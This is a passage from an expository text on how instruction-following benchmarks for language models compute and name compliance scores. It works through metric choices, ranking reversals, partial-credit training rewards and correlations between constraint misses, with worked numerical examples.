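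An average by type is useful when a test contains far more constraints of one kind than another, but the choice of types can decide the result. In AGENTIF, the test of instructions for AI agents, Qi and colleagues classify each constraint in two ways. One is by what it concerns: formatting, meaning or the use of tools. The other is by how it appears in the prompt: as a plain statement, with a condition attached, or through examples. Averaging their published rates over each set of types gives:

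| Model | Constraint rate | Average over what constraints concern | Average over how they appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.8% | 56.1% | 59.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.9% | 54.9% | 61.5% |

DeepSeek-R1 ranks first on the average in the last column because it does better on constraints with conditions and constraints shown through examples. These two types make up a small share of the test but carry two thirds of the weight in the average.

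### How the ranking can reverse

Suppose two models answer the same four prompts, each with five constraints:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 3 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 4 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Constraint rate | 16 of 20 (80%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Full-compliance rate | 0 of 4 (0%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

Model A has the higher constraint rate, and model B has the higher full-compliance rate. B misses more constraints, but all its misses are in two responses, while A misses one in every response. The prompt average equals the constraint rate here, so it adds no information.

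Published results contain similar reversals, though mostly between models with close scores. In AGENTIF, o1-mini has the highest constraint rate, 59.8% compared with 58.1% for QwQ-32B, but QwQ-32B has the highest full-compliance rate, 27.2% compared with 26.9%, a gap of about two responses across 707 prompts. The reversal is clearer between DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek-R1 is 1.3 points ahead on the constraint rate but 2.7 points, or about 19 responses, behind on full compliance.

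### Giving some constraints more weight

All four rules treat a missed topic and a missing conjunction as equally serious. A weighted share changes this by giving each constraint a weight *w*ⱼ:

weighted share = Σⱼ (*w*ⱼ × *s*ⱼ) / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ

If topic has a weight of 4 in the volcano prompt and the other four constraints each have a weight of 1, the off-topic sentence "We did not sleep, but we ate" scores 4 out of 8, or 50%. With equal weights it scored 80%. Even without explicit weights, a test can give one kind of constraint more influence on the score by including more of that kind, as Harness-IF does with rules that oppose a model's habits.

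A weighted share still lets a response make up for a serious failure by meeting enough minor constraints. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CFBench*, a test of 1,000 Chinese prompts, prevent this by dividing requirements into primary and secondary. A response that misses any primary requirement scores 0. If it meets them all, its preliminary score is

0.5 + 0.5 × *A*,

where *A* is the share of secondary requirements met. The response passes if this score is above 0.8, a threshold that Zhang and colleagues based on user feedback. The *priority satisfaction rate* is the share of responses that pass.

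In effect, a response has to meet every primary requirement and more than 60% of the secondary ones. With one or two secondary requirements, it has to meet them all, and with four or five, it can miss only one. Meeting three out of five fails because it gives a score of exactly 0.8.

The priorities change some rankings. GPT-4 Turbo met every constraint in 58.1% of CFBench prompts, compared with 56.1% for ERNIE 4 Turbo, but ERNIE had the higher priority satisfaction rate, 69.0% to 67.2%. When ERNIE missed a constraint, its response more often still passed under the priority rule. Whether that makes it the better model depends on whether users agree with the labels, since moving a single requirement from secondary to primary can turn a pass into a fail.

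### Dependent and inapplicable constraints

A missed constraint can make success on a later one meaningless. Wen and colleagues account for this in ComplexBench, their 2024 test of requests with chains and choices. They first get a verdict on each question separately. They then change a "yes" to a "no" if the response failed any question on which that one depends:

adjusted result = own result × results of all its prerequisites.

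In a chain of tasks, every question about a later task depends on the questions about the task before it. When the model must choose between branches, every question about a branch depends on whether the model chose the right one. The final score is the constraint rate of the results after adjusting for these dependencies.

Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *LsrIF*, use a milder rule for training. They multiply each later result by a discount, λ, once for every earlier step that the response missed. For a chain of three steps with one miss, a plain average always gives two thirds, but the other rules take account of where the miss occurs:

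| Results of the three steps | Plain average | Failure passed on | Discount with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, met, met | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Met, missed, met | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| Met, met, missed | 67% | 67% | 67% |

ComplexBench scores matched human judgments slightly better when failing one constraint also meant failing the constraints that depended on it. People compared 500 pairs of responses and chose the better one or called a tie. The scores matched their choices 61.4% of the time with dependencies and 57.4% without. A judge that scored each response from 1 to 10 matched them 51.2% of the time. The gain from dependencies is only about 20 pairs, but it is in the expected direction.

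The rule can also be too harsh. If a response gives the wrong year for the Mona Lisa, its account of the painting's influence may still be useful. And if a judge wrongly marks the first step as failed, the response loses credit for the whole chain. Test designers should therefore mark a dependency only where the later result has no value without the earlier one.

If a constraint's condition does not hold, its cell is empty rather than 0, so *n*ᵢ and *t*ₖ in the basic formulas should count only the constraints that apply. If none of a prompt's constraints apply, its share is 0 divided by 0, and some programs will count the prompt as fully compliant because it contains no misses. It is better to drop such prompts from the score and report how many were dropped.

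### Consecutive levels

FollowBench also has a measure designed for its growing lists of constraints. Each request has five versions, and a response passes level *n* if it meets all *n* constraints. The *consistent satisfaction level* is the number of levels the model passes in a row, starting from the first, averaged over the *g* requests:

CSL = (1/*g*) × Σᵢ maxₗ (*l* × *S*ᵢ₁ × *S*ᵢ₂ × … × *S*ᵢₗ),

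where *S*ᵢₙ is 1 if the model passes level *n* of request *i*. A model that passes levels 1, 2, 4 and 5 scores 2, because the failure at level 3 ends the run.

GPT-4 scored 3.3 and GPT-3.5 scored 2.9. Jiang and colleagues interpret such scores as an upper limit of about three constraints. An average of 3.3 does not establish that limit, because a model would also score 3.3 if it passed all five levels on two thirds of the requests and failed the first level on the rest.

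Models often pass harder levels after failing an easier one, but the measure gives no credit for those passes. After GPT-4 failed a level, it also failed the later ones only 42.2% of the time. Its pass rates at the five levels add up to an average of 3.67 levels passed per request, so the measure discarded more than a third of a level. Weaker models were more consistent in their failures, and the figure for ChatGLM3-6B was 64.0%. The measure suits a user who adds requirements one by one and stops at the first failure, but the full-compliance rate at each level gives more information.

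### Combining graded results

Some systems keep fractional grades instead of converting them to 0s and 1s. In *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a judge gives 0 or 1 for requirements such as exact formatting and any value between 0 and 1 for requirements such as level of detail. The table compares three ways to combine such grades for a prompt with five constraints. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five grades.

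| Grades | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The mean lets high grades on some constraints make up for low grades on others, while the minimum depends only on the lowest grade. The geometric mean falls between them, but it is 0 if any grade is 0. If every grade is 0 or 1, the minimum and the geometric mean are both 1 for a response that meets every constraint and 0 for any other, so averaging either one over the responses gives the full-compliance rate.

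Grades also need to mean the same thing before they are combined. A grade of 0.8 for tense might mean that 80% of the verbs are in the past tense, while 0.8 for length might mean that the text is 20% too long. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) uses programs to check some constraints, scoring each 0 or 1, and averages these scores with a model's estimated probability that the response meets each of the other constraints. That probability measures confidence that the response complies, rather than how closely it complies. If a response clearly misses a constraint by a small amount, its probability should be close to 0 but its grade should be close to 1.

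Turning grades back into 0s and 1s can hide partial failures. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MOSAIC, a test with up to 20 constraints on texts such as marketing emails. Its programs return fractions and its judge gives marks from 1 to 10. These results are put on a common scale, and any result of at least 0.5 becomes a 1. A response that half-met every constraint would therefore count as fully compliant.

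### Choosing a rule for the purpose

A separate rate for each constraint is the most useful result for diagnosis. In MOSAIC, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 77% on formatting constraints, but it put the text into lists with dashes only 7% of the time and produced the requested JSON 97% of the time. A developer could act on the separate rates but would learn little from the average. In the earlier example, model A might make the same mistake in all four responses, in which case correcting it would raise both of the model's scores to 100%.

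If a pipeline rejects any text that violates a constraint, the full-compliance rate with strict checking is the right measure. Model B would supply two usable texts out of four and model A none, so A's higher constraint rate would not help. The full-compliance rate should cover only the constraints that the pipeline enforces. If the pipeline tolerates some violations, a rule with primary and secondary requirements better reflects how much each failure matters.

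An editor who corrects every draft can instead use the constraint rate as a rough guide to the work involved. Model A's drafts need four corrections and model B's need five. The guide is rough because changing a pronoun takes seconds, while changing the topic means starting again. B does have the advantage that half its drafts need no corrections, although the editor still has to read them to find out.

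### Partial credit as a training reward

Developers also use these scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and becomes more likely to produce those that earn higher rewards. A score that is good for evaluating the final model isn't necessarily a good reward for training it. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) rewards the share of constraints a response meets, while *Rufus-Air* (2026) gives a positive reward only if the response meets all of them.

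The argument for partial credit is that a model may fully comply too rarely to learn from an all-or-nothing reward. A common training method called GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. If a model fully complies 5% of the time, the chance that every response in a group of eight fails is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Under an all-or-nothing reward, those responses all get 0 and the model learns nothing from comparing them. Partial credit would still give a response that meets four constraints a higher reward than one that meets three.

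Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeIF*, compared several rewards on two small Qwen3 models. They used prompts with 1 to 12 constraints, many of which applied to particular parts of the response, such as every paragraph. The table gives the full-compliance rate on their 1,000 test prompts:

| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5.2% | 7.2% |
| All or nothing | 10.5% | 14.2% |
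| Share of constraints met | 12.8% | 17.7% |
| Mean of graded results | 14.1% | 16.0% |
| ScopeIF's combined reward | 15.3% | 19.6% |

Rewarding a model for the share of constraints it met produced more full compliance than rewarding it only for meeting all of them. The same judging model provided the training rewards and scored this test, so some of the gains could come from learning to satisfy that judge. However, the all-or-nothing, share-met and combined rewards ranked in the same order for full compliance on IFBench, which scores responses with programs.

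The combined reward gives credit for near misses but keeps it small. For each part of the text that a constraint covers, a program or judge measures how far the response is outside the permitted range. The grade is

grade = e^(−3*v*),

where *v* is the size of the error relative to a typical value for that constraint. Suppose three paragraphs must have 100 words each and one has 120. If 100 words is the typical value, then *v* = 0.2 for that paragraph and its grade is 0.55. The geometric mean of the three grades, 1, 1 and 0.55, is 0.82, which becomes the grade for the whole constraint. The reward for the response is then

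reward = (number of constraints met + mean grade of those missed) / number of constraints.

If the response meets the other four constraints, it earns (4 + 0.82) / 5 = 0.96. A response always earns less than one that meets one more constraint, however close its near misses are. A simple mean of graded results doesn't guarantee this. With the 8B model, the simple mean led to full compliance less often than the plain share of constraints met, even though it gives more detailed partial credit.

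The case against partial credit is that a model trained with it may learn to meet only the easy constraints. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two constraints. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward enabled it to learn both. When the model initially met each constraint about equally often, both rewards tended to work well.

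A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model meets an easy constraint 90% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time, independently. With partial credit, its average reward is

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475.

A response that meets only the easy constraint earns 0.5, slightly above average, so training makes such responses more likely. With the all-or-nothing reward, the same response earns 0, below the average of 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, and only responses that meet both constraints are above average. Shang and colleagues proved, in a simplified setting, that responses with middling rewards can delay progress for an arbitrarily long time.

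An uneven start does not always cause this problem. In some of Shang and colleagues' other experiments, the model learned both constraints quickly with partial credit even though one was much easier, and sometimes the all-or-nothing reward failed. They also cite earlier work in which models that almost never fully succeeded did better when training started with partial credit and later switched to all-or-nothing.

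These results are compatible with those from ScopeIF. Its prompts averaged almost five constraints, and the untrained models rarely met them all, so an all-or-nothing reward gave them little to learn from. With only two constraints, full successes can be common enough for an all-or-nothing reward to work. Before choosing a reward, developers can measure how often the model already meets every constraint and how much its success rate varies between constraints.

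The share of constraints met also doesn't show which constraints a response missed. With five constraints, missing any one of them gives a reward of 0.8. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) calls this type of reward ambiguous and the all-or-nothing type sparse. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) makes the same criticisms and avoids both problems by deleting from the prompt the constraints that a failed response missed, so that the response meets all the remaining ones.

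The structure of the prompt matters in training too. When Ren and colleagues removed the special treatment of chains and choices from the reward used to train a 7-billion-parameter model, its full-compliance rate on CFBench fell from 47% to 42%. Its IFEval score also fell, from 71.5% to 67.6%, although IFEval's prompts contain no chains or choices.

### One name for different scores

These scores don't have standard names. In IFEval, *prompt-level accuracy* is the full-compliance rate. MOSAIC has a measure with almost the same name, which Purpura and colleagues describe as an estimate of the number of perfectly compliant responses, but their formula averages the share of constraints met in each response. A model that met nine of ten constraints in every response would score 90% on MOSAIC's measure and 0% on IFEval's.

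*Instruction-level accuracy* is just as confusing, because "instruction" can mean one constraint or the whole prompt. The abbreviation CSR, for constraint satisfaction rate or constraint success rate, has at least three meanings:

| Name | Where it appears | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level accuracy | IFEval | Full-compliance rate |
| Prompt-level accuracy | MOSAIC | Prompt average |
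| Instruction-level accuracy | IFEval | Constraint rate |
| Instruction-level accuracy | ScopeIF, *Replay Failures as Successes* | Full-compliance rate |
| CSR | CFBench, *SciMIF* | Prompt average |
| CSR | AGENTIF | Constraint rate |
| CSR | CIFE, the test of programming tasks | Strict adherence |

CFBench calls the prompt average CSR, while Gunnu and colleagues call it the *soft satisfaction rate* in CIFE. *Instruction success rate* or *instruction satisfaction rate* (ISR) is used more consistently, and means the full-compliance rate in CFBench, AGENTIF, SciMIF and ScopeIF.

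Scores computed with the same formula may not be comparable. ComplexBench and SciMIF both report a *decomposed requirements following ratio*, which pools all the questions, as the constraint rate does. But before applying the formula, ComplexBench marks a question as failed if any question it depends on failed, so its score is lower than the plain constraint rate whenever this changes a verdict.

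### Which IFEval score people report

With strict and loose versions at both levels, IFEval has four official scores. The table gives all four for the original GPT-4 test by Zhou and colleagues and for three models that Wen and colleagues tested for ScopeIF, together with the average of the four:

| Model | Prompt, strict | Prompt, loose | Instruction, strict | Instruction, loose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
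| GPT-4 (2023) | 76.9 | 79.3 | 83.6 | 85.4 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.0 | 88.4 | 89.3 | 91.6 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3-8B with ScopeIF training | 90.4 | 92.2 | 93.3 | 94.6 | 92.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.0 | 93.0 | 92.8 | 95.2 | 92.8 |

Gemini beats the original Qwen3-8B on all four scores when both models are compared on the same score, but comparing Qwen's loose instruction-level score (91.6%) with Gemini's strict prompt-level score (90.0%) would make Qwen look better. The trained Qwen model leads Gemini on both strict scores and trails it on both loose ones, so the ranking of these two models depends on which score is used.

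Model developers follow different conventions. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) gives the average of all four scores. The *Sabiá-3 Technical Report* (2024) has columns labelled only "Loose" and "Strict". These appear to be prompt-level scores, because the text describes a model as getting a point only for following every instruction. *Eureka* (2024), an evaluation of several developers' models, reports strict scores at both levels.

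Recent papers differ as much in the scores they report. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) reports only strict prompt-level accuracy in its main text, for simplicity. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) uses loose instruction-level accuracy, but also describes its measure as the proportion of constraints met per instruction, which sounds more like a prompt average. Ren and colleagues report loose prompt-level accuracy. *DIAL* (2026) uses strict prompt-level accuracy for overall results and strict instruction-level accuracy for separate categories, which suits the measures' different purposes.

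Practice varies, so averaging the four scores is not the standard protocol, although *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) calls it that. The average is also hard to interpret because it mixes two ways of counting successes with two ways of checking them. GPT-4's average of 81.3% is neither the share of instructions it followed nor the share of prompts it fully satisfied. Readers also can't recover any of the four scores from the average.

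A label such as "IFEval, prompt-level, strict" removes most of the ambiguity about how a score was calculated. For a less familiar test, evaluators should give the formula and explain any weights, cut-offs, dependencies and empty cells. If they also publish the result table, readers can calculate any unreported scores they need.

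## How meeting each constraint relates to meeting them all

Suppose a model meets each of five constraints in 90 of 100 responses. It misses each constraint ten times, for 50 misses in all, and its full-compliance rate depends on how those misses are spread across the responses. The rate is 50% if every miss is in a different response and 90% if the same ten responses contain all the misses.

The same reasoning gives limits for any set of constraints. If a model meets constraint *j* at a rate of *p*ⱼ, its full-compliance rate *F* lies in the range

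1 − Σⱼ (1 − *p*ⱼ) ≤ *F* ≤ the smallest *p*ⱼ.

The lower limit is 1 minus the sum of the miss rates for each constraint, calculated as if no response missed more than one. If the result is negative, the limit is 0. The upper limit holds because a model can't meet all the constraints more often than it meets the one it misses most.

Misses are *independent* if missing one constraint makes a response neither more nor less likely to miss another. The full-compliance rate is then the product of the separate rates:

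*F* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

For five constraints at 90%, this is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The table gives the limits and the product when all the constraints have the same rate:

| Rate for each constraint | 5 constraints: lowest | Independent | Highest | 10 constraints: lowest | Independent | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 95% | 99% | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| 95% | 75% | 77% | 95% | 50% | 60% | 95% |
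| 90% | 50% | 59% | 90% | 0% | 35% | 90% |
| 80% | 0% | 33% | 80% | 0% | 11% | 80% |

When a model meets each constraint at a high rate, the product of those rates is close to the lowest possible full-compliance rate, because independent, rare misses seldom fall in the same response. The full-compliance rate can therefore be well above the product if misses cluster in the same responses, but only slightly below it if they are spread out.

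The calculation needs each constraint's separate rate, because using the average can give the wrong result. If a model always meets four constraints and meets the fifth half the time, it meets all five 50% of the time. Its average rate is 90%, however, and 0.9⁵ again gives 59%.

### The same requests with one to ten constraints

Harada and colleagues built ManyIFEval to isolate the effect of the number of constraints. They took 216 requests from IFEval and kept 15 of its 25 types of instruction, dropping those that were hard to combine or that models rarely followed even when given alone. Each request appears in ten versions, with one to ten compatible instructions, for 2,160 prompts in all. Programs check whether the model followed each instruction.

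The models date from 2024 and early 2025:

| Model | Constraint rate: 1 instruction | 5 | 10 | Full compliance: 1 instruction | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | 100% | 98% | 98% | 100% | 90% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 94% | 93% | 95% | 72% | 48% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96% | 94% | 92% | 96% | 71% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 89% | 85% | 94% | 57% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 85% | 75% | 95% | 40% | 2% |
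| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 81% | 74% | 91% | 37% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80% | 65% | 55% | 80% | 8% | 0% |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B perform almost equally well when given one instruction, and their published IFEval scores are also almost equal. When given ten instructions, GPT-4o follows all of them ten times as often as Qwen2.5-72B does.

Adding constraints lowers full compliance because a model has more chances to miss one and because each constraint can become harder to meet alongside others. GPT-4o follows a single instruction 94% of the time. If that rate stayed the same with ten instructions, it would follow all ten 0.94¹⁰, or 54%, of the time. Its rate for each instruction actually drops to 85% with ten, which gives 20%, close to the measured 21%. The extra chances to fail therefore account for the fall from 94% to about 54%, and the lower rate for each instruction accounts for most of the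 rest. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same calculation gives 60% with the single-instruction rate and 48% with the ten-instruction rate, so most of its decline comes from the extra chances to fail.

Harada and colleagues tested the product more carefully, with a separate rate for each type of instruction. They estimated the rates on about half the prompts and predicted full compliance on the other half, which used different requests. The table gives the average error across six models, where 0.21 means 21 percentage points:

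| Prediction | 5 instructions | 10 instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Product of rates measured in isolation | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Product of rates measured in company | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Beta-binomial model | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Logistic model, number of instructions only | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Logistic model, number and types | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The first two rows separate two meanings of interference. Adding more instructions makes a model less likely to follow each one, which is why rates measured in isolation are such poor predictors of how often it follows them all. But after accounting for these lower rates, missing one instruction is a weak predictor of whether the same response will miss another.

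The error of 0.02 at ten instructions is low partly because three of the six models fully comply at most 4% of the time, so any prediction near zero is accurate for them. The error of 0.04 at five instructions is more informative. Averaging over many combinations can also hide pairs of instructions that conflict and pairs that help each other.

One constraint that a model rarely meets can hold its full-compliance rate well below what its average predicts. In StyleMBPP, a second test from Harada and colleagues, 500 small Python problems come with one to six style rules. Given all six, Claude 3.5 Sonnet met 80% of the rules on average. Full compliance would be 26% (0.80⁶) if it met each rule independently at that rate, but it was only 1%. The model kept lines within 79 characters in 97% of programs when that was the only rule, but in only 2% when the other five were present, so its full-compliance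 rate could not exceed 2%. GPT-4o had no such weak point. It met 94% of the six rules, for which the same calculation gives 69%, and fully complied 68% of the time.

To measure how often a model meets each constraint when the others are also present, evaluators must run the prompts that combine them, and they could then count the fully compliant responses directly. Multiplying the per-constraint rates is therefore more useful for explaining a full-compliance rate than for forecasting one.

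The logistic model needs only the number of instructions, *n*. It assumes that

log(*F* / (1 − *F*)) = *a* − *b* × *n*,

where *F* / (1 − *F*) is the odds of full compliance and *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to the data. In other words, each added instruction multiplies the odds by the same factor. GPT-4o's published rates give roughly *a* = 2.2 and *b* = 0.36, so each instruction multiplies its odds by 0.70. The curve puts full compliance at 60% for five instructions and 20% for ten, compared with the measured 57% and 21%. It does worse for a single instruction, at 86% compared with 94%.

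About 500 prompts, 50 for each number of instructions, were enough for stable predictions. Predictions were less reliable for prompts with more instructions than the training prompts had. The average error at ten instructions was 0.03 when the training prompts had up to nine instructions, 0.09 with up to seven and 0.15 with up to five. Much longer lists may also follow a different pattern. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with 10 to 500 required keywords, in which the strongest models' performance stayed steady up to a point and then declined sharply, which a curve fitted only to the steady part would not predict.

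### When misses fall in the same responses

The results from Xu and colleagues fit independence less well. The program-checked part of ComplexIF has 1,245 tasks, each a conversation with four to ten user turns and one to three constraints from IFBench. The earlier replies in the conversation are the same for every model, and only the final reply counts. The table gives averages over 14 models. For the last column, each model's own constraint rate is raised to the power of the number of constraints, and the results are then averaged:

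| Constraints | Tasks | Constraint rate | Full compliance | If misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 573 | 33.4% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| 2 | 457 | 40.1% | 20.5% | 17.2% |
| 3 | 215 | 37.6% | 12.5% | 6.2% |

The rate of full compliance falls with each added constraint, although the rate of meeting individual constraints doesn't. With three constraints, full compliance is still twice the rate predicted if each constraint were met independently. Xu and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that every model exceeded the prediction, by an average of 3.0 points with two constraints and 6.0 with three.

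Constraints of unequal difficulty might seem to explain the excess, but on their own they don't. Suppose half the constraints are easy, with a success rate of 80%, and half are hard, with a rate of 10%. The average is 45%, and its square is 20%. If the test pairs constraints at random, a quarter of the pairs are easy-easy, half are mixed and a quarter are hard-hard. The expected full-compliance rate is

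0.25 × 0.64 + 0.50 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.20,

exactly the same. Unequal difficulty produces an excess only if hard constraints tend to appear together.

The solvability filter could also explain why the real constraint rate rises from one constraint to two. Xu and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, met all its constraints in at least one of up to eight attempts. If that model had the success rates in the example, a task with one hard constraint would pass the filter 57% of the time, but a task with two would pass only 8% of the time. Among the remaining tasks, a tested model with the same success rates would meet 55% of single constraints and 61% of paired ones. However, the researchers also rebalanced the mix of constraints after filtering.

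The filter doesn't explain the excess, however. In the example, the surviving pairs have a full-compliance rate of 35%, slightly below the 37% that independence predicts, because the filter removes most of the hard-hard pairs. It also removes pairs that no response could satisfy, which brings full compliance closer to the predicted rate but not above it.

Xu and colleagues attribute the excess to the tasks, since some may make every constraint in them hard to meet. An example shows that this could be enough to explain it. Suppose a model meets each constraint 60% of the time in half the tasks and 20% of the time in the other half, and that its misses within each task are independent. Its constraint rate is then 40%. With two constraints per task, it fully complies (0.36 + 0.04) / 2 = 20% of the time, whereas multiplying the constraint rates gives 16%. With three, the figures are 11% and 6%.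 These figures are close to the real ones.

The explanation could work, but that doesn't show it is right. Of the 1,168 tasks that the researchers analysed for difficulty, 36% were not solved by any of the 14 models, but some of those tasks may contain very hard constraints. One constraint requires a story of 26 sentences starting with the letters A to Z in order, and 12 of the models never met it. Predicting success on each task from the rates at which models meet its particular constraints, as Harada and colleagues did, would help to separate hard tasks from hard constraints.

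Misses also cluster when a whole response fails. An empty response counts as missing every constraint, and about 4% of the proprietary models' responses were empty. These empty responses alone would raise the models' full-compliance rate with two constraints about one point above the product. The open-weight models also exceeded the product but produced almost no empty responses, so their excess must have another cause.

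The excess is larger in the part of ComplexIF that uses judges. On tasks with 15 to 20 requirements, models met 84% of the requirements and fully complied 28% of the time, compared with the roughly 9% that would be expected if they met each requirement independently. However, there are only 24 such tasks, and each judge assessed all of a task's requirements in one call, except those a program could check. A judge's overall impression of a response could therefore have influenced several verdicts.

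Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models with up to 12 constraints, all checked by programs. With eight constraints, the models met 41% of constraints and fully complied 5.7% of the time. If each constraint were met independently 41% of the time, full compliance would be below 0.1%. The gap between these rates can't show how strongly misses cluster, because the averages combine models as different as GPT-5.5, which met 80% of constraints across the whole test, and Kimi K2.6, which met 16%. The strongest models supply most of the fully compliant responses, while the weakest lower the average constraint rate, so independence has to be tested for each model separately.

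Vasileva measured the correlation between misses for pairs of constraints. It is 0 if misses are independent, positive if they tend to occur together and negative if they tend to occur apart. Vasileva separated the results by model and by number of constraints, then took the median over models for each pair. The average correlation was only 0.067, but even weak correlations can affect full compliance. Suppose five constraints are each met 90% of the time. If misses were independent, full compliance would be 59%. If every pair had a correlation of 0.067, it would be 63% under a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary from prompt to prompt.

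Most of the strongest correlations had a mechanical explanation. For example, one constraint set the number of sentences and another required the sentences' first letters to spell a word, so a response with the wrong number of sentences was likely to fail both.

Medians can also hide models whose misses cluster heavily. Over the whole test, Llama 3.1 405B met 46.4% of constraints and fully complied 12.4% of the time, while for DeepSeek V4 Pro both figures were 22.4%. Part of DeepSeek's result comes from weighting, since long prompts count for more in the constraint rate. DeepSeek also left out the required answer tags in about a quarter of its responses. The checkers then scored everything it had written, including any reasoning, which could make a response fail many constraints at once.

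Giving a model five attempts at the same prompt helped less than it would have if the attempts were independent. For the three models that Vasileva tested this way, the largest increase in the share of prompts with a fully compliant response was 22 to 24 percentage points, whereas independent attempts would have added 51 to 54. Some prompts are evidently hard for a model every time, which is consistent with difficulty varying between prompts.

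### Pairs that help or hinder each other

MOSAIC, the test by Purpura and colleagues, is designed to detect relationships between particular constraints. Its 4,000 prompts ask for a marketing email, product review, FAQ entry or internal memo about one of eight products. Each prompt has 1 to 20 constraints from a pool of 21. Among prompts with the same number of constraints, each constraint appears about equally often. Programs check formatting, wording and sentence length, and GPT-4o-mini judges qualities such as tone.

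For each of seven models, the researchers calculated correlations between meeting one constraint and meeting another. For Qwen3 8B, for example, keeping paragraphs short had a correlation of 0.78 with keeping the body short. For most models, using the required keywords correlated negatively with reaching a target level of readability (−0.28 for Llama 3.3 70B). Keywords like "noise cancellation" contain long words, which lower the readability score.

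Other correlations differed between models. One constraint asks for a special marker at the start of the content, and another asks for the response in JSON. Their correlation was −0.53 for Qwen3 8B and 0.63 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Purpura and colleagues interpret Qwen's result as a structural conflict between the two constraints.

Yet Qwen3 8B included the marker in 100% of the responses that required it and met the JSON constraint in 99.6%. Since the marker's 0-or-1 results were all 1, nothing can correlate with them. The correlation presumably comes from the fractional scores that the checkers gave before rounding, and it may reflect small differences among responses that passed.

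Even a correlation between actual misses doesn't prove that one constraint causes a model to miss another. Suppose a model meets constraints X and Y independently, at 90% each in short prompts and 50% each in long ones. With equal numbers of short and long prompts, each constraint has an overall rate of 70%, and the model meets both in

(0.81 + 0.25) / 2 = 53%

of responses. The product of the overall rates is only 49%, and the correlation is 0.19, although neither constraint affects the other. MOSAIC appears to pool prompts of different lengths in this way, and it reports correlations above 0.20. A judge that gives higher marks to all aspects of a well-written text could also create positive correlations. That may help to explain Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation of 0.92 between positive language and the absence of contradictions, both of which it achieved almost every time.

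A correlation can also miss a total conflict between two constraints. If a model always writes JSON and leaves out a required heading whenever a prompt asks for both, its success rates on those prompts are 100% and 0%. Neither result varies, so no correlation can be computed. Comparing these rates with those from prompts that contain only one of the constraints would reveal the conflict.

In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) made this kind of comparison for all 231 pairs of 22 instructions. For each pair, they subtracted the product of the separate rates from the share of responses that met both. Fifteen pairs were logically impossible, such as a maximum of 50 words with a minimum of 150. About 12% of the others failed significantly more often than the product predicted. For example, no response combined exactly five bullet points with a section on assumptions. The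 JSON instruction was involved in more conflicts than any other. The patterns varied considerably between the three models tested, with rank correlations of only 0.23 to 0.28.

These conflicts are consistent with the weak correlations Vasileva found, because that test excluded incompatible combinations. But Anand and Chattaraj chose combinations at random for their longer prompts. In their test, Claude Sonnet 4.6's constraint rate fell from 96% with one instruction to 60% with twenty. A prompt with 20 of the 22 instructions almost always contains at least one impossible pair, so some of that decline doesn't reflect the model's ability.

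We can directly test whether one constraint affects another by comparing the 32 versions of the volcano prompt. Eight pairs include the past-tense constraint and differ only in whether they also require a negation. If the model uses the past tense in 90% of responses without the negation constraint and 80% with it, adding the negation constraint lowers the past-tense rate by ten points. This drop would appear even if misses on the two constraints were independent in the prompts that include both.

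### Position in a prompt and in a conversation

Purpura and colleagues also measured adherence by a constraint's position in the list. The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models did better on constraints near the start, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude did better on later ones. Adherence for Claude and Gemini was very high at position 19 and dropped sharply at position 20.

The method mixes the effect of position with that of list length, because the figure for each position covers every prompt long enough to have one. Every prompt has a position 1, but only those with 20 constraints have a position 20. Suppose a model meets 95% of constraints in lists of up to ten and 75% in longer lists, at every position. With equal numbers of short and long lists, its rate is 85% at position 1 and 75% at position 15, so it would seem to favour early constraints even though position has no effect.

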